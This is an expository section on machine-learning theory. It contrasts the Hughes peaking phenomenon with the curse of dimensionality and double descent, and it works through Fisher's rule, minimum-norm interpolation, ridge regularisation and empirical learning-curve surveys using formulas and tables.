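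## How this differs from the curse of dimensionality and double descent

In Duin's test on Trunk's data, the error of Fisher's rule spiked at 50 features, the same as the number of training examples. This spike is not the Hughes phenomenon, although authors call both effects "peaking". The terms "curse of dimensionality" and "double descent" refer to effects that partly overlap with these two. Comparing the horizontal axes of their plots makes the terms easier to tell apart.

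### Three horizontal axes

| Horizontal axis | Held fixed | Usual name for the rise in error | Does the error come down again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Training examples | Hughes phenomenon, peaking | No |
| Training examples | Features | Peaking, sample-wise double descent | Yes |
| Training examples | Features | Dipping | No |
| Model parameters | Training examples | Double descent | Yes |

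Viering and Loog call a plot of error against any measure of a model's flexibility a "complexity curve". A feature curve is also a complexity curve if each feature brings new parameters. An extra feature adds one weight to a linear rule, and an extra yes-or-no feature doubles the number of cells in Hughes's machine. In the nearest-neighbour rule, an extra feature adds no parameters and only changes the distances between objects.

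A designer can also add parameters without adding features, for example by giving a neural network more hidden units. The Bayes error then stays the same because the features are the same. A curve of error against the number of parameters shows the effect of extra flexibility, but not whether another feature would help.

### The curse of dimensionality

Richard Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" in his work on dynamic programming, a method for planning decisions in stages. The phrase refers to difficulties that arise because volume grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A hundred evenly spaced points cover a line of length 1 at intervals of 0.01, but a ten-dimensional unit cube needs $10^{20}$ points for the same spacing. As dimensions are added, a sample of fixed size soon leaves most of the space empty.

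The curse of dimensionality affects Hughes's machine because it estimates each cell's probabilities only from the examples in that cell. Accuracy also peaks in Trunk's problem, but the curse is not the cause, because his rule does not need examples near every new object. Keeping the estimation noise in his formula, $d/m$, as small as the signal $H$ (the sum of the squared means) takes about 19 examples for 100 features, 134 for 1,000 and 1,022 for 10,000. The number of examples needed grows more slowly than the number of features, but any fixed sample eventually becomes too small.

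The curse of dimensionality does not always cause peaking either. As features are added, the distances between random points become nearly equal relative to their size, which can make the nearest neighbour almost meaningless. The same regularity can help a classifier, and it is why accuracy approaches 100% in Chandrasekaran's family of independent features.

### Why Fisher's rule has a spike

Fisher's rule can't be computed when its estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. A common substitute is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix only along directions where the training examples vary and ignores the others. Krijthe and Loog study a closely related version that uses linear regression to predict class labels coded as +1 and −1. With more examples than features, it makes the same decisions as Fisher's rule. With more features than examples, many sets of weights reproduce the labels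 exactly, and the method picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm fit.

The interpolation threshold is the point at which a model has just enough freedom to fit every training example exactly. For this regression it lies at $d=m$, where the error spikes because of the division by tiny estimated variances described earlier. With 50 examples and true variances of 1, the smallest estimated variance falls from about 0.09 with 25 features to practically zero with 50. Beyond 50 features, the pseudo-inverse skips the directions with no variation, and the smallest remaining estimate grows again, to about 0.17 with 100 features and 1 with 200.

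Krijthe and Loog tested this explanation by fixing the number of features and adding examples, which approaches the threshold from the other side. Each new example adds a direction that the rule has to invert. When they added two labelled objects at a time, the error rose before the threshold. When they added the same data but kept the number of inverted directions fixed, the error tended to fall. The added data were therefore useful, and the error rose because the new directions were badly estimated.

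The spike also shows up in the size of the weights. Reproducing $m$ labels using $d$ features of pure noise takes weights whose squares add up to about $m/(d-m)$. With 50 examples, the sum is 10 for 55 features, 1 for 100 and 0.05 for 1,000. Large weights add noise to the prediction for every new object. More features make the weights smaller, because the fit is spread over more of them.

### Both effects on one curve

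Raudys's approximation for Fisher's rule has a counterpart on the far side of the threshold. In Trunk's problem, the expected error is approximately

$$\bar\varepsilon\approx\Phi\!\left(-\frac{H}{\sqrt{F\,(H+d/m)}}\right),\qquad F=\begin{cases}\dfrac{m}{m-d} & \text{if } d<m,\\[2mm] \dfrac{d}{d-m} & \text{if } d>m.\end{cases}$$

With $F=1$, this is nearly Trunk's formula for a rule that estimates only the means. The factor $F$ accounts for the error added by inverting the covariance matrix, and it is infinite at $d=m$. The table uses the 25 objects per class from the 37steps test, so $m=50$.

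| Features $d$ | Error of the nearest-mean rule | Error of the minimum-norm fit |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 4.8% | 6.9% |
| 25 | 3.4% | 9.7% |
| 45 | 2.9% | 27% |
| 55 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 100 | 2.7% | 8.6% |
| 270 | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| 1,000 | 7.7% | 8.2% |
| 10,000 | 25% | 25% |

The error of the minimum-norm fit reaches a first minimum at about 11 features, spikes at 50 and reaches a second, lower minimum at about 270. Only the rise after 270 features is peaking in the sense used for feature curves, because the rise to the spike is temporary. This later rise has the same cause as the one in Trunk's original example. When features far outnumber examples, the minimum-norm fit behaves almost exactly like the nearest-mean rule, so its error approaches one half in the same way.

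The two effects also respond differently to useless features. Adding 50 features of pure noise to the first 50 of Trunk's features lowers the error of the minimum-norm fit from about one half to 10.6%, according to the formula. Marina Skurichina and Duin found such an improvement experimentally in 1998. Dropping 39 of the original 50 features instead would lower the error further, to 6.9%.

Unlabelled examples delayed the Hughes rise in Shahshahani and Landgrebe's farmland images, but Krijthe and Loog found that they can make the spike worse. With 50 features and 20 labelled examples, adding unlabelled examples to the covariance estimate raised the error faster than adding labelled ones. The unlabelled examples increased the number of inverted directions without improving the estimates of the class means. On most of Krijthe and Loog's eight benchmark data sets, the classifier seemed unlikely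 ever to do better than one that ignored the unlabelled examples.

### From 1989 to "double descent"

*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the history. In 1989 F. Vallet and two colleagues found the spike in learning curves of the minimum-norm fit on artificial data. A year later Manfred Opper and colleagues proved, for particular settings with very many features, that performance improves on either side of $d=m$. In 2000 Duin published feature curves on real data that look much like the curves that later made double descent famous.

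The name "double descent" comes from *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018; journal version 2019), by Mikhail Belkin, Daniel Hsu, Siyuan Ma and Soumik Mandal. They wanted to explain why very large models that fit their training data exactly can still predict well. Besides linear methods, they showed double descent in two-layer neural networks and random forests. Loog and colleagues wrote their letter to correct the impression that nobody had noticed double descent earlier, but they acknowledged that the 2019 findings go well beyond the linear case.

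Loog and colleagues point out that the linear support vector machine showed no spike in the older experiments. It still showed a Hughes rise on Trunk's data in the 37steps test, so a classifier can have one effect without the other. However, *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* cites work in which a spike does appear for classifiers trained on the hinge loss, the penalty that support vector machines use, or on its square.

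### Whether the second fall refutes the U-shape

In the textbook account of the U-shape, a more flexible model has less bias (systematic error from being too simple) but more variance (sensitivity to the particular sample). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that the split into bias and variance still holds when error falls a second time, but variance does not always grow with the number of parameters. Variance can become very large at the threshold and shrink beyond it if training selects a smooth or small-weight solution. The text also warns that double descent does not mean larger models always predict better.

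A regression example shows how much depends on the order of the features. Suppose 1,000 independent features with variance 1 fully determine an outcome, the weight of feature $i$ is proportional to $1/i$, and there are 50 training examples. Let $s$ be the share of the outcome's variation carried by the features in the model, and $u=1-s$ the share carried by those left out, which acts as noise. For normally distributed features, the expected squared error of the minimum-norm fit, as a share of the total variation, is

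$$u\,\frac{m-1}{m-d-1}\ \ (d\le m-2),\qquad s\left(1-\frac md\right)+u\left(1+\frac{m}{d-m-1}\right)\ \ (d\ge m+2).$$

An error of 1 is what a designer gets by always predicting the average.

| Features $d$ | Error, most useful features first | Error, random order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 1.24 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 1.99 |
| 40 | 0.08 | 5.23 |
| 50 | infinite | infinite |
| 57 | 0.21 | 8.81 |
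| 100 | 0.51 | 1.87 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In random order, the best result comes from using all 1,000 features, although it is barely better than using none. With the most useful features first, 25 features are about twenty times better than the full set. The error falls to a second minimum at 57 features and then rises again. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019) draws the same contrast between features chosen at random and "prescient" selection of the best ones. The random case suits problems with many features, each too weak for a designer to identify.

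*Double Descent* (2024) says that double descent is more about underfitting than overfitting, and that seeing it takes "some dross" among the models. The formula helps explain this remark. In this example the only noise is $u$, the part of the outcome that the model leaves out. If the first 50 features explained everything, $u$ would be zero and there would be no spike. But the remark is too broad as a general rule, because random errors in the outcome itself produce a spike even if the model omits nothing.

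In *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2019) worked out when a classifier has lower error past the threshold where it can fit the training data perfectly than before it. They analysed logistic regression trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps. If a linear boundary can separate the training classes perfectly, this training converges to the boundary with the widest margin. A classifier only has to put each example on the correct side of the boundary, while regression has to reproduce a number, so a classifier reaches its threshold with fewer features. In their model, the threshold never exceeds one feature for every two examples.

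They then varied how quickly the features lose value:

- If all features are equally strong, the lowest error lies beyond the threshold at every signal strength they plotted.
- If the features weaken fast enough, the lowest error lies before it. In their fastest case, features numbering a quarter of the examples already carry 67% of the total signal.
- If the features weaken at all in their model, the error can also form a second U beyond the threshold.

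Their curves for training sets of different sizes cross, so more examples can raise the error. When the model used 40% of the available features, the error was lowest with the smallest of three training sets and highest with the largest, which had three times as many examples. The model was probably close to its threshold with the largest set and far beyond it with the smallest. *Analytic Study of Double Descent in Binary Classification* (2020) extends the analysis to classifiers trained by least squares, and the two papers together show that the shape of the curve depends on both the data and the loss function.

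On Trunk's type of data, the minimum-norm classifier's error approaches zero as $d$ grows only if $H$ grows faster than $\sqrt d$, the same condition as for the nearest-mean rule. Trunk's features don't meet this condition, but equally strong features do, so Bickel and Levina's worst case does not apply to them.

### New theory on exact fits

*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives precise formulas for the error of minimum-norm regression, including for correlated features and features from a random one-layer network. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports that such results are rigorous for linear regression, random features and kernel methods, but that a complete theory is still missing.

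*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) distinguishes the information a model stores about its training labels from the part that affects its predictions on new inputs. Beyond the threshold, the minimum-norm fit reproduces every label, so the amount it stores stays the same. The error falls because less of the stored noise affects predictions on new inputs. This matches the shrinking weights described above and explains how a model can memorise its training data and still improve as features are added.

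Fitting the training data exactly rarely gives the best predictions, however. *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* (2026) compares minimum-norm regression with methods that adjust the fit separately along each direction of the training data. In the limit of many features and examples, minimum-norm regression has infinite error at the threshold and is worse than the best of these methods elsewhere. *Shrinkage to Infinity* (2025) shows that multiplying the minimum-norm weights by a constant greater than one can also lower the error under general conditions. This helps when predicting quantities, but it cannot improve a linear classifier with its boundary at zero, because scaling the weights does not change which side of the boundary an object falls on.

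### What ridge regularisation removes

Ridge regularisation, the standard remedy for the spike, adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of squared weights to the training error. A larger $\lambda$ gives smaller weights. The penalty affects the matrix inversion in the same way as in regularised discriminant analysis.

In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved that a well-chosen penalty removes the temporary rise completely in some cases. They considered linear regression on independent normal features with equal variance. If the true weights have squared length $\|\beta\|^2$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the best penalty is

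$$\lambda=\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{\|\beta\|^2},$$

which does not depend on the number of examples. With this penalty, more examples never raise the expected error, whatever the true weights and however small the sample. The proof uses the fact that adding a row to the data table cannot reduce any of its singular values, which measure how strongly the examples vary along each direction. Each term of the error shrinks as these values grow.

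They also proved that larger models are never worse with the best penalty, where a model of size $d$ sees $d$ random combinations of the original features. In experiments, the performance of random-feature classifiers and convolutional neural networks also improved steadily when the penalty was tuned. However, they constructed an example with non-normal features and uneven noise in which more data raises the error even with the best penalty. For normal features with unequal variances, they could only conjecture that the ordinary penalty is enough to prevent this.

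The second theorem applies to random combinations of features, which resemble features added in random order, so it does not rule out the Hughes phenomenon when features are added in order of usefulness. In the regression example above, the error with the 25 most useful features is at most 0.05. With all 1,000 features, no noise is left, so the best penalty is zero and the error is 0.95. Tuned ridge therefore removes the spike from both columns of the table but leaves the rise in the first.

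The same is true of Trunk's classification problem. Ridge treats all directions in feature space alike, so its error depends only on the length of the vector of true means, not on its direction. Averaged over all directions, no rule does better than the nearest-mean rule, so no ridge penalty can beat it on Trunk's data. As the penalty grows, ridge approaches the nearest-mean rule, whose error has no spike but still climbs to one half as features are added.

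Removing the Hughes rise requires a heavier penalty on the weaker features, such as the decreasing weights for Trunk's problem or a prior that remains reasonable as features are added. Nakkiran and colleagues call the guarantee for a known prior trivial. Their own theorems are stronger in one respect, because they hold for each fixed problem.

*A Hierarchy of Risk Certificates for Representation-Based Prediction* (2026) proves that the argument that the best rule can ignore a new feature also holds for whole groups of features under a fixed limit on the weights. Like the original argument, the proof covers the best available rule, not the trained one.

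### How often real learning curves misbehave

In *LCDB 1.1*, Cheng Yan, Felix Mohr and Tom Viering computed learning curves for 28 methods on 265 data sets, 72 of them from a curated benchmark. They trained each method on samples of increasing size, with 25 repetitions. They called a curve ill-behaved if the error rose significantly at any point or if the improvements did not steadily diminish. They left two methods out of the main analysis, one of them the quadratic rule, because some of its results were not reproducible.

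| Curated data sets | No scaling | Every feature scaled to the same range | Every feature scaled to the same variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill-behaved curves | 14.3% | 13.5% | 11.2% |
| Peaking (temporary rise) | 4.4% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Dipping (lasting rise) | 7.1% | 8.5% | 6.3% |

The same method classes 8.1% of curves as ill-behaved in the earlier version of the database, which had fewer sample sizes. The tests allow up to 5% false alarms, so the overall share of peaking curves would mean little by itself. But the peaks are concentrated in a few learning methods. Fisher's rule peaked on 37.5% of the curated data sets, while gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, peaked on none. The Fisher figure is probably too low because the smallest training set had 16 examples. About 15% of the data sets have fewer than 16 features, so their spikes would come before the curve starts.

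Scaling the features did not change how often Fisher's rule peaked. For the ridge classifier, putting every feature on the same range cut the share of peaking curves from 13.9% to 1.4%, but giving them the same variance only cut it to 12.5%. Presumably the first kind of scaling makes most features smaller, so the same penalty restrains their weights more. Some neural network peaks occurred because the software trains on small batches, and at certain sample sizes the last batch contained only one or a few examples, which disrupted training.

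Yan, Mohr and Viering used only default settings and did not test whether tuning would remove the bad behaviour. The theorems of Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a tuned penalty would remove many of the ridge classifier's peaks. The database varies only the number of examples, so it cannot show how often error on real data rises without falling again as features are added.
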